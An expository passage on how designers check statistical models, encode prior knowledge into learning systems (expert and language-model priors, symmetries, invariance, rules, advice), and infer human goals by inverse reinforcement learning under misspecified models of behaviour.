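People find most regularities by building a model, looking for ways the data don't fit it, and changing it. Statisticians call this cycle Box's loop, after George Box. The coin whose runs double in length shows how it works.

After 63 flips, the fixed-bias model has already failed the check that counts switches between heads and tails. The designer revises the model so that each flip repeats the previous one with some fixed probability. Of the 62 flips after the first, 57 repeat the previous flip, so the designer estimates this probability at 92%. Simulations from the revised model average about 5 switches, matching the data, so it passes the check. It also predicts much better because it is wrong only on the first flip of each run.

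The designer then looks at the lengths of the runs, which are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Under the revised model every order of these lengths is equally likely, so six runs would come in increasing order of length at most one time in 720. The designer revises the model again, so that each run is twice as long as the last.

This third model fits the data perfectly, but the designer chose it after seeing them, so it needs a new test. It predicts that the next 64 flips will be heads and the one after that tails. The model with a 92% chance of repetition gives this outcome a probability of about 3 in 100,000. If it happens, the designer has good reason to believe that the runs double in length.

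At each step, a person had to think of a feature to check and a change to make. Since 2024, researchers have tried giving both jobs to language models. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), Li, Fox and Goodman had a language model write statistical models as short programs, criticize how they fitted the data, and propose improvements. The resulting models were about as good as ones designed by human experts.

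A language model may also report faults that aren't there. *CriticAL* (2024), by Li, Vajipey and colleagues, limits this by having the language model only propose features in which the data might differ from the statistical model's predictions, then using a significance test to decide whether they do. When the researchers planted discrepancies in artificial data, the system reliably found them without reporting false ones. Its criticisms also helped a language model improve on human-designed models of real data. The test is essential because a language model can easily propose many features. But if it proposes 100 and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about five will look wrong even when the statistical model is correct.

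Choosing what data to collect was harder. In *BoxingGym* (2025), Gandhi, Li and colleagues gave language models ten simulated scientific problems in which they had to design experiments and explain the results. GPT-4o did poorly at both, and adding an explicit statistical model didn't reliably help. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and there are now much more capable models, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

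A language model can supply many general facts that a designer might not think of, such as how predators affect their prey. It has to be given local facts, such as that a particular shop changes its papaya supplier in winter. It also can't check a model against data that nobody has collected, and some data can't be collected because the mistake that would produce them would kill everyone who could record it.

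### Does the world favour learners?

No learner can do well in both possible worlds when one button leads to heaven and the other to hell, so a guarantee requires an assumption that rules out at least one of those worlds. In an online exchange about Kosoy's research programme, she and a critic disagreed about what a learner should assume.

Kosoy suggested that people avoid traps largely because the world is forgiving. A single person or small group can rarely ruin all of humanity, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. She compared history to a series of trials, each one a human life. She noted that this explanation is not encouraging about advanced AI, though she later called that remark very speculative.

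The critic answered that people avoid traps by thinking. For example, they dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by using scientific knowledge that nobody is born with and nobody could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was apparent, and that a danger that has to be handled correctly the first time is different. This is a strong reply, since people could notice and correct the mistake of using CFCs.

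Her other evidence was that billions of years of random changes in evolution have not produced an organism that destroyed all life. She thought the best explanation was that destruction on that scale is hard. The critic pointed out that most species have died out, and that an outcome in which 99% of people died would be no comfort. A selection effect also weakens her evidence, because nobody would be here to discuss it if an organism had destroyed all life.

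Kosoy then proposed a more careful assumption, that each new layer of the world is safe to explore for a learner that has studied the layers before it. A weak learner explores first and seldom falls into traps. A stronger learner then takes over, using what the weak one found, and also seldom falls into traps, and so on. Evolution, humanity and individual people could be successive learners of this kind. If, to use invented figures, each learner had a one in a million chance of disaster per year and ran for a thousand years, each stage would add a risk of about 0.1%, and ten stages would add about 1%.

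The critic doubted that people could explore even their present layer fully, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that a learner doesn't need to try what it already knows to be bad. But the critic imagined a learner that assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial. If it uses Thompson sampling, it has a 5% chance of acting on that hypothesis in each learning period, so after 14 periods it is more likely than not to have started a war. Kosoy expected the learner to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, and suggested a mathematical way to get this result.

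Her suggestion starts from a broad prior and lowers the weight of environments in which the learner would do badly:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−β × regret).

Here β sets the degree of optimism. The definition is circular because the learner's behaviour depends on the new weights, so the weights must agree with the behaviour they produce.

The critic called this a hack. It assumes the world is good to the learner in some magical way, when the learner should expect the world to be good in the specific ways people know about. In the two-button example, let the regret be 1 for the wrong button and 0 for the right one, and let β be 5. If the learner presses A, the world in which A leads to heaven gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the other, so the learner is more than 99% sure that A is the right button. But if it presses B, the same formula makes it just as sure of B, so its confidence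 comes only from its own choice.

The critic offered a list of facts instead. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally. The effects of most actions fade, as when motion turns into heat. Where a small change has large, predictable effects, as in a computer, someone usually built the system and understands it. Small things can serve as models of big ones, as a city can for a nation. People nearby often want to help, as parents do when they make a home safe for a child.

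These facts are more useful to a designer than general optimism because each can be checked and each helps identify which actions are safe. If effects fade with distance, a learner can try a new chemical reaction on a milligram in a sealed room and expect no harm to the rest of the city. Kosoy found the list reasonable and added another candidate, that many natural quantities follow smooth mathematical functions whose values in one region determine their values everywhere. Someone who knows that a curve is a parabola can predict its height at x = 3 from three exact points between x = 0 and x = 1. If the curve might switch to a different formula beyond x = 2, no number of points below x = 2 would be enough.

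The critic would also give up guarantees across a broad class of environments and rely on a good prior for our own. Kosoy objected that a cautious prior can stop a learner from ever finding out that it is wrong. A learner that thinks raising its left arm may lead to hell will never raise it. She added that optimism has worked well so far, since early experimenters with electricity and chemicals knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. The critic partly agreed, accepting that we need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe.

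Those experimenters also worked with small amounts of energy. Kosoy observed that several of the critic's facts amount to the claim that the world is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it. The evidence for these facts comes from the actions of people and weaker learners, so a far more capable system could be the first to find an action whose effects don't fade.

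## Building a designer's knowledge into a learning system

A designer may know that the effects of most accidents fade with distance, but this knowledge makes a learning system safer only once the designer encodes it. There are several ways to do this, which differ in how much work they take and in what happens if the designer is wrong.

| Way to encode a fact | Example | Main cost | How it fails |
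|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | The object weighs about 100 grams | Getting reliable numbers from people | A confident but wrong prior outweighs the data |
| Set of priors | Such objects average 100 grams and vary by at most 5 | Computation, and more cautious answers | The truth lies outside the set |
| Built-in symmetry | Turning a molecule doesn't change its energy | Specialized design | The symmetry doesn't quite hold |
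| Altered copies of the data | Each molecule in many orientations | Longer training | The system learns the symmetry only roughly |
| Data from several environments | X-rays from five hospitals | Collecting data from each one | The next hospital differs in a new way |
| Fixed rule | A server rejects data sent before a greeting | Finding a rule with no exceptions | The system never tries what the rule forbids |

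### Getting a prior from experts

A prior can be wrong and still help. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of σ. An expert guesses the weight beforehand, is off by δ, and gives her guess a standard deviation of τ. The laboratory can combine her guess with n readings or just average the readings. A condition in Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, implies that using the guess gives an expected squared error at least as small if

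n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ².

Let σ be 10 grams and δ be 3 grams. If the expert puts τ at 2.5 grams, the left side is negative, so her guess helps however many readings the laboratory takes. If she makes the same guess but puts τ at 1 gram, it helps only up to the 14th reading. Her overconfidence alone makes the guess harmful after that, and by 100 readings the expected squared error is 2.5 times what it would have been without the guess.

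Experts are often overconfident. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) describes how the Australian Department of Defence forecast losses of an aircraft it had never flown. On questions with known answers, the average expert's 90% intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time. Each expert privately gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lay between the two extremes. The experts then compared answers at a two-day workshop and revised their own in private, and the organizers averaged the results. Both the discussion and the averaging improved the intervals. Other protocols get a whole distribution from each expert. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) describes the "roulette method", in which the expert distributes chips among bins to form a histogram.

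Testing experts on questions with known answers also shows which of them to trust. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed a 5% significance test of statistical accuracy, but most studies had at least one who did. In 42 of the 49 studies, giving more weight to experts who did well on some of the test questions produced better scores on the remaining questions than weighting all experts equally.

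Few statisticians routinely use methods for eliciting prior knowledge. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) attributes this partly to a lack of ready-made tools and convincing success stories, but acknowledges that some of its explanations lack direct evidence.

### Getting a prior from a language model

Language models make priors much faster to obtain. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) reports that using a language model in a brain cancer study saved weeks over asking people. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) used language models to help detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. They asked a language model, in 100 different wordings, how strongly each measurement should affect the prediction, and combined the answers into one prior. The resulting detector became accurate over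 six months earlier in the study than one with an uninformative prior, because it needed fewer labelled cases. The data were private, so the language model could not have memorized them.

Other tests have found smaller benefits. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for priors on unusual statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of medical conditions. The priors were about as informative as five data points. Adding o4-mini's prior to 30 data points about company finances gave a better estimate than the data alone in 82% of cases. For health statistics, it did so in 50% of cases, no better than chance.

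Zou and Liu ran a stricter test, comparing language models' priors with the best of several standard priors that use no outside knowledge. On 18 problems chosen by a fixed rule, with 20 data points each, the language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 2 to 7% on six problems and made little difference on eight. On the other four, it increased the error by 9 to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data, with descriptions that omitted how the data were generated. The language model was small and cheap, so a stronger one might do better.

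Language models seem to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the models got directions right but that their moderately informative priors were often too confident. Zou and Liu generated data from known formulas, such as the one for the speed at which a particle sinks in a liquid, without showing the formula to the language model. The model gave every relevant variable the right sign and every irrelevant one an effect of zero, but its effect sizes were inaccurate.

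Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% intervals and found that these contained the truth only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort had no consistent effect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less overconfident. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence by using 30% of the questions, with their true answers, to calculate how much to widen the intervals on the rest. This correction is reliable only if later questions resemble those used to calculate it.

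Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because they make similar mistakes. According to the brain cancer study, three language models gave nearly the same priors, and three human experts would be unlikely to agree so closely. That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Zou and Liu found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions, and models from two companies. Suppose 20 answers each have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.95. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of about 0.98, but someone who treated the errors as independent would expect 0.22.

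Much of the shared error arises because a language model asked how bathrooms affect the price of a house tends to give the price difference between houses with many bathrooms and houses with few. Houses with many bathrooms are also bigger, so this difference overstates what an extra bathroom adds to the price of a house of a given size.

The safest remedy Zou and Liu tested is to mix the language model's prior with a vague one and adjust their weights by how probable the data are under each. If the two start with equal weight and the data are 20 times as probable under the vague prior, the language model's prior falls to about 5% of the weight. The mixture's error stayed within 7.5% of the best choice's in every outside test. A rule that either used the language model's prior in full or discarded it was up to 13.9% worse than the best choice.

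### When knowledge is too vague for one prior

An expert may know the average weight of a kind of object and roughly how much the weights vary, but not whether the weights form a bell curve or two clusters. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) develops methods for this situation. The designer specifies the set of all priors consistent with the expert's knowledge, then chooses the estimator whose largest expected error over that set is smallest. This is the same worst-case rule as for credal sets. If the set contains only one prior, the method is ordinary Bayesian estimation.

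Suppose the objects average 100 grams with a standard deviation of at most 5 grams, and the scale's errors again have a standard deviation of 10 grams. The best rule moves a fifth of the way from 100 towards the reading, so a reading of 130 grams gives an estimate of 106. The expected squared error is at most 20 whatever the shape of the distribution, compared with 100 for the raw reading. But if the objects' standard deviation is actually 20 grams, the rule's expected squared error is 260, and the laboratory would have done better to ignore the expert and use the raw reading.

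In this example, a short formula gives the answer. Most problems have no such formula, so Qiu and Luedtke use algorithms that search for an estimator on finer and finer grids of possible distributions. They argue that writing down a few such limits is no harder than choosing a full prior, and often easier.

### Building in a symmetry or teaching it

A symmetry is a change that leaves the answer the same or changes it in a predictable way. A square Go board, for example, looks the same after any of eight rotations and reflections. Suppose a program must label each of the 100 points on a ten-by-ten board as a good or bad opening move. Symmetry sorts the points into 15 groups whose members share a label, so the program has only 15 labels to learn. Under the bound used earlier for papayas, an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence takes 1,479 examples without the symmetry and 301 with it.

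A designer can build a symmetry into the system so that it must give the same answer for two versions of the same input. Convolutional layers in image networks do something similar by applying the same small filter at every position. The alternative, data augmentation, adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated ones, so that the system can learn that rotation doesn't matter. This works with any architecture, but it takes more training and the system may learn the symmetry imperfectly.

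If a designer builds a false symmetry into a learning system, no amount of data can correct the resulting error. A program that treats rotated images as identical can't tell a 6 from a 9. One that treats mirror images as identical can't distinguish two forms of a drug that differ only in handedness, though they may act differently in the body.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has used both approaches. AlphaFold 2 had a component designed so that rotating a protein wouldn't affect its calculations. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Structure Prediction of Biomolecular Interactions with AlphaFold 3*, report that they left this symmetry out of the new architecture to simplify it, and instead randomly rotated and shifted the molecules during training. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on many tasks, but it also differed from AlphaFold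 2 in other ways, so this doesn't show that removing the symmetry helped. Nothing in AlphaFold 3 enforces the known handedness of molecules either, and on one benchmark 4.4% of its predictions contained errors of handedness, even though its inputs included structures with the correct handedness.

A more controlled comparison favours built-in symmetry. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks with and without it to predict how solid objects interact. The symmetric networks needed less data, although plain networks caught up when they trained for long enough on data augmented with rotated copies. With equal computation, the symmetric networks did better at every budget tested.

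### Does scale make built-in knowledge unnecessary?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods using growing computing power eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says researchers' knowledge helped at first in each field but later held progress back.

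Later work on images supports him. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested a network with much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional one. It did somewhat worse after training on about a million images, but better after training on up to 300 million.

The same result shows that the argument is weaker when data is scarce. Cheaper computers don't give a hospital with 300 patients any more patients to learn from. In *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2022) built rotational symmetry into a model of the forces between atoms. Their model outperformed existing ones with up to a thousand times less training data.

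General methods can also work with little data if they are first trained on other problems. Zou and Liu's tests included TabPFN, a network trained in advance on artificial data tables. With 20 data points, its error was 5 to 10% higher than that of the best method with an explicit prior on three of four problems. On the fourth, California house prices, its error was less than half that of the best such method, but it had no lead by other measures of error.

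The case for scale is weaker in unfamiliar conditions. KataGo, for example, has had trouble with ring-shaped groups. This shows that a general method can miss a simple regularity when its training data rarely require it, though it doesn't prove that a hand-built rule for rings would have worked better.

Sutton's argument is most persuasive when data and computation are plentiful and the system will face conditions like those in training. It gives a designer little reason to withhold a local fact that no amount of past data contains, such as next week's runway closure.

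### Learning what stays the same across environments

A designer may know that conditions differ from place to place without knowing exactly how. Suppose a shadow on a chest X-ray means pneumonia 80% of the time at each of two hospitals. Among patients X-rayed with a portable scanner, 90% have pneumonia at one hospital and 60% at the other. A program that pools the data might rely on signs of the portable scanner, but one that looks for relations that hold at both hospitals would rely on the shadow.

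*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) points out that methods of this kind, called invariance methods, assume that the hospital has no direct effect on the diagnosis. If a third hospital has stricter criteria and diagnoses pneumonia in only 60% of patients with the shadow, no sign on the X-ray relates to the diagnosis in quite the same way at every hospital. A method that strictly keeps only stable relations would then discard the shadow too.

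Their alternative gives each hospital its own shift, which raises or lowers all predictions for that hospital. The model learns how much these shifts vary and averages over them when predicting for a new hospital. If the shadow raises the log-odds of pneumonia to 1.39, a probability of 80%, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 1, the prediction for a new hospital is less certain, at about 76%.

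Slavutsky and Blei tested this on four tasks of predicting whether a molecule would be active in a laboratory test, treating each family of molecules as a separate environment.

| Task | Ignoring environments | Best invariance method | Modelling a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 77.1% |

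On the second task, every invariance method was less accurate than a method that ignored the environments. The new method's figures should be treated with some caution, because on two of the tasks its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition, which could happen if it classified nearly every molecule as inactive. Simulations support the method more clearly. It came close to the best possible result when the environments differed only by a shift, and it still did better than the alternatives when the environments differed in more complicated ways.

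### When the knowledge is wrong

Some experiments on learning how software behaves show how different kinds of false knowledge affect the learning. The learner sends sequences of messages to a system and builds a model of its states from the responses. Many sequences only produce errors, so in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) give the learner a reference that separates permitted sequences from forbidden ones. For a simplified version of TLS, a protocol that secures web connections, a reference might forbid sending data before a greeting and an exchange of keys.

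A correct reference can greatly reduce the number of messages a learner needs. With one, the learner needed about 8,400 messages on average to learn a 115-state component of a chip-making machine. Without a reference, the standard method had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of a million messages, and an improved method had found 73.

A reference is sound if every sequence it forbids fails, and complete if every sequence it permits works. Kruger and colleagues tested two learners on 18 versions of TLS with 30 runs each. One learner assumes only that the reference is sound, and the other assumes that it is both sound and complete.

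| Reference | Learner assuming soundness | Learner assuming both |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Always right | Always right |
| Sound but incomplete, written from the official specification | Always right | Always reported a violation |
| Correct reference with four changes | Wrong in 55.6% of runs, no warning | Always reported a violation |
| Inferred from 10,000 random message logs | Wrong in 87.1% of runs, no warning | Reported a violation in 85.3% of runs, wrong without warning in about 10% |

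An incomplete reference permits some sequences that fail, so the learner can detect the mistake when it tries one and gets an error. An unsound reference forbids sequences that work. If it wrongly lists a second data message as always causing an error, the learner never sends one, so it never finds out that the system would have accepted it, and its model contains the false error. The learner that assumed both properties caught most of the bad references only because they also permitted some sequences that fail.

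This is a general reason to be cautious about encoding a fact as a fixed rule. A designer who is unsure of a rule could have the system occasionally try something the rule forbids, as long as this can't do permanent harm.

Kruger and colleagues also describe a learner that uses the reference only to decide what to try first. They prove that it ends with the right model even if the reference is wrong, as long as its tests eventually expose any mistake. It may need extra queries, up to a constant times n × o², where n is the number of states in the system and o the number in the reference. On TLS, this learner was usually about as fast as one with no reference, while the learner that relied on a sound reference was always faster.

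### Using advice without depending on it

In some problems, a designer can limit in advance the harm from wrong advice. Suppose a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. If she rents for 100 days and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid had she known the season's length, and no fixed plan can guarantee much better.

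Suppose she also has a forecast. If she trusts it completely, she buys at once when it predicts a long season, and wastes nearly $100 if the snow melts the next day. When it predicts a short season, she never buys, and there is no limit to how much she might overpay. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar (2018) propose a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast exceeds 100 days, she rents for 100λ days and then buys. Otherwise, she rents for 100/λ days before buying. With λ = 0.5, those periods are 50 and 200 days.

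| Forecast | Actual season | Cost with the forecast | Cost without it | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 150 days | $150 | $200 | $100 |
| Long | 51 days | $150 | $51 | $51 |
| Short | 51 days | $51 | $51 | $51 |
| Short | 250 days | $300 | $200 | $100 |

In general, she pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times if it is wrong. These limits are 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for λ = 0.1. With λ = 1, the forecast makes no difference and both limits are 2, the same as without a forecast.

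If renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $100, a skier who responds to a forecast of a long season by renting for 100λ days and then buying has spent 100(1 + λ) dollars. That is 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the season is long, and about 1 + 1/λ times if it ends just after she buys. Buying earlier lowers the first ratio but raises the second, so no fixed purchase date avoids the trade-off.

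The right λ depends on how reliable the forecast is. If the forecast is right with probability p, the two worst-case ratios for λ = 0.5 average 1.5p + 3(1 − p), which is below 2 when p is above two thirds. A skier with a less reliable forecast might do better to ignore it.

Her losses are limited because she can always rent for another day at little cost. When one button leads to heaven and the other to hell, the system has no such fallback, and no choice of λ can protect it if it follows the wrong advice.

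## Inferring what people want from an inaccurate model of their behaviour

A system that is wrong about what a person wants may never detect the error, because it can observe what the person does but not the goal behind it. An error in a weather forecast is easier to detect, because the weather can be observed.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a goal from behaviour. It looks for a reward function, which gives a number to each outcome, that would explain the behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inference requires a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants.

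### The usual human models

The simplest human model says that people always choose the best option. Since people obviously make mistakes, most researchers use the Boltzmann-rational model instead, in which better options are only more likely:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) ÷ Σ e^(βQ(b)).

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after choosing a, and the sum runs over all the options b. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. A third model, maximum causal entropy, describes someone who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

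Suppose someone drinks tea on 60% of days, coffee on 30% and water on 10%. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model implies that she values tea ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than coffee, and coffee ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than water. If β were really 2, both differences would be half as large, but the ranking of the drinks and the ratio of the differences would be the same.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

A wrong model of a person can predict their behaviour perfectly and still lead an algorithm to infer the wrong goal. This is the most severe form of the hidden-variable problem in the example of the shop that didn't record the temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal.

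One approach describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, if a man sets his alarm for six, switches it off and sleeps until nine, his behaviour fits a wish to get up early under one planner and a wish to sleep late under another.

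| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up early | Sensibly in the evening, badly when half asleep |
| Nothing at all | He would do this whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid everything he does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To sleep late | He does the opposite of what a planner like the first would recommend |

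All five explanations predict the same actions, so watching him for longer can't show which one is right. A system that acts on the wrong one could do great harm. Its losses under a goal and under the opposite goal add up to a fixed total, as with the buttons that lead to heaven and hell, so under one of the two goals it loses at least half of the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't work here, though it is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems for ordinary prediction. Any explanation of the man's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table add only a few lines of code to a description of what he does, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last one adds two minus signs to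 the first, so those two are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for wine or for chocolate. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

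The designer therefore has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Asking the man what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and a planner that reverses everything would reverse his answer too. Trusting his answer is a normative assumption, though a modest one that would rule out most of the table.

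### Misjudging actions, information and plans

After a designer has ruled out the absurd planners, an algorithm can still make more ordinary errors about a person. Steinhardt and Evans describe three in a 2017 essay.

Software that infers what people want from their behaviour can mistake a reflex for a deliberate action. For example, in a video of a cockpit, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the software labels the blow as deliberate, it will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. It can't correct the label from the video, because the camera doesn't record the mental process before the blow.

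An algorithm can also misjudge what a person knows. For example, someone might walk to a café for a drink and find it closed. If the algorithm assumes she knew the opening hours, it will infer that she wanted a walk.

Algorithms that reward accurate prediction can also misinterpret long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which he enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of his days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets the details of two days wrong scores 98%, so the algorithm would select the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that the way he works would reveal his purpose, but they point out that linguists once expected models built on grammar to predict text better than models that treated it as a chain of words, and were wrong. They suggest concentrating on the predictions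 most closely tied to the goal. In this example, the designer could look at what people do when the goal is cancelled halfway through.

A simulation of procrastination shows how confident an algorithm can become in a wrong answer. A student has nine days to write a paper, which takes 1 unit of effort, and she waits until the last day. One algorithm assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational student would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days the algorithm is very confident that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she does finish, its estimate returns only to about where it started, because it now attributes her whole record to noise. Another algorithm, which allows for people giving too much weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

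### Options the person didn't have

An algorithm that misjudges someone's options can infer the opposite of what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in an expensive, flashy pack. A cheaper pack with more peanuts was on the shelf, but she didn't notice it because its packaging was dull. A robot that assumes she saw both packs concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

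Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot considers two goals. A thrifty shopper would value the flashy pack at 1 and the plain one at 3, and a shopper who likes the packaging would value them at 3 and 1. With β = 1 and both packs on offer, the thrifty shopper would buy the flashy one 12% of the time and the other shopper 88% of the time. Each flashy purchase therefore multiplies the odds against thrift by 7.4, and after three they are about 400 to 1. If the robot knew she had noticed only one pack, it would learn nothing from her purchases, since both kinds of shopper would have bought it.

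Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids where a route to a goal could cross lava. A robot saw one route that a person had chosen and inferred how much the person disliked lava and long journeys. The table shows the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so a value below zero means that the error happened to help.

| Who had the best route | Person's options and the robot's assumed options | Average regret | Highest regret |
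|---|---|---|---|
| It was in both sets | Each set has some routes the other lacks | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Only in the robot's assumed set | The robot's set includes all of the person's | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only in the robot's assumed set | Each set has some routes the other lacks | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most errors did no harm, but a few did a great deal. The worst errors happened when the person's choice was the worst of the routes the robot assumed were available. For example, suppose a person has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that shorter and safer routes were available, and leaves out the even worse one, it infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

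Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options instead of too few. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, it normally includes something worse than what the person chose, which prevents a complete reversal. This would not have helped with the shopper, who had noticed only one pack. There was no worse option to include, and the robot's error came from assuming an extra one. A wrong model is easier to detect when the person does something outside the robot's set, and the robot can then fall back on a safe default.

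### What each human model can tolerate

These examples don't show how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the aim of research on this question as finding out how much misspecification has to be removed before the inferred goal is accurate.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models of behaviour can contain and still lead to an acceptable inference. They assume unlimited data and accept an inferred goal if it has the same best behaviour as the true one or, under a stricter standard, if it ranks all possible behaviour in the same order.

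| Human model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person tries every action and chooses the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on varied behaviour |

The tea drinker shows the difference between the last two columns. If she prefers coffee to water but drinks water more often out of habit, the Boltzmann model still identifies tea as her favourite, but it ranks water above coffee. The optimal model can't rank coffee and water even when it is correct, because someone who always drinks tea reveals nothing about which of the two she prefers. The Boltzmann model's tolerance doesn't extend to the student who procrastinates, because she chooses the worse action on most days.

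In a later paper, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between goals. The distance is 0 if two goals rank all behaviour alike, 1 if they rank it in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Let f be the assumed human model and g the way the person really behaves, so that each turns a reward function into behaviour. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

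- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the most important. When the algorithm observes g(R₂) and infers an R₁ that explains it under f, this R₁ must be close to the true R₂. The second condition requires the model to work when it is correct, and the third requires that the algorithm never observe anything that is impossible under f.

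The main results are discouraging. If the model assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, the inferred goal can be at least 0.5 away from the truth, which means it may have nothing to do with what the person wants. The discount rate is the weight a person gives to the next step's reward relative to the current one's. This result holds for all three standard models and almost any others that discount in this way.

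An algorithm can't distinguish between goals that differ only by a trade it assumes the person is indifferent to. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.9, the algorithm assumes 0.89, and she values the direct route to work 5 more than the scenic one. A false goal might add that the scenic route loses her 890 immediately and gains her 1,000 on the next step. At 0.89 the loss and gain cancel out, so under the algorithm's assumption the false goal explains her behaviour as well as the true one. At 0.9 the trade is worth 900 − 890 = 10, which exceeds 5, so the false goal favours the scenic route. A smaller error doesn't remove the problem. If the algorithm assumes 0.8999, a loss of 89,990 and a gain of 100,000 have the same effect.

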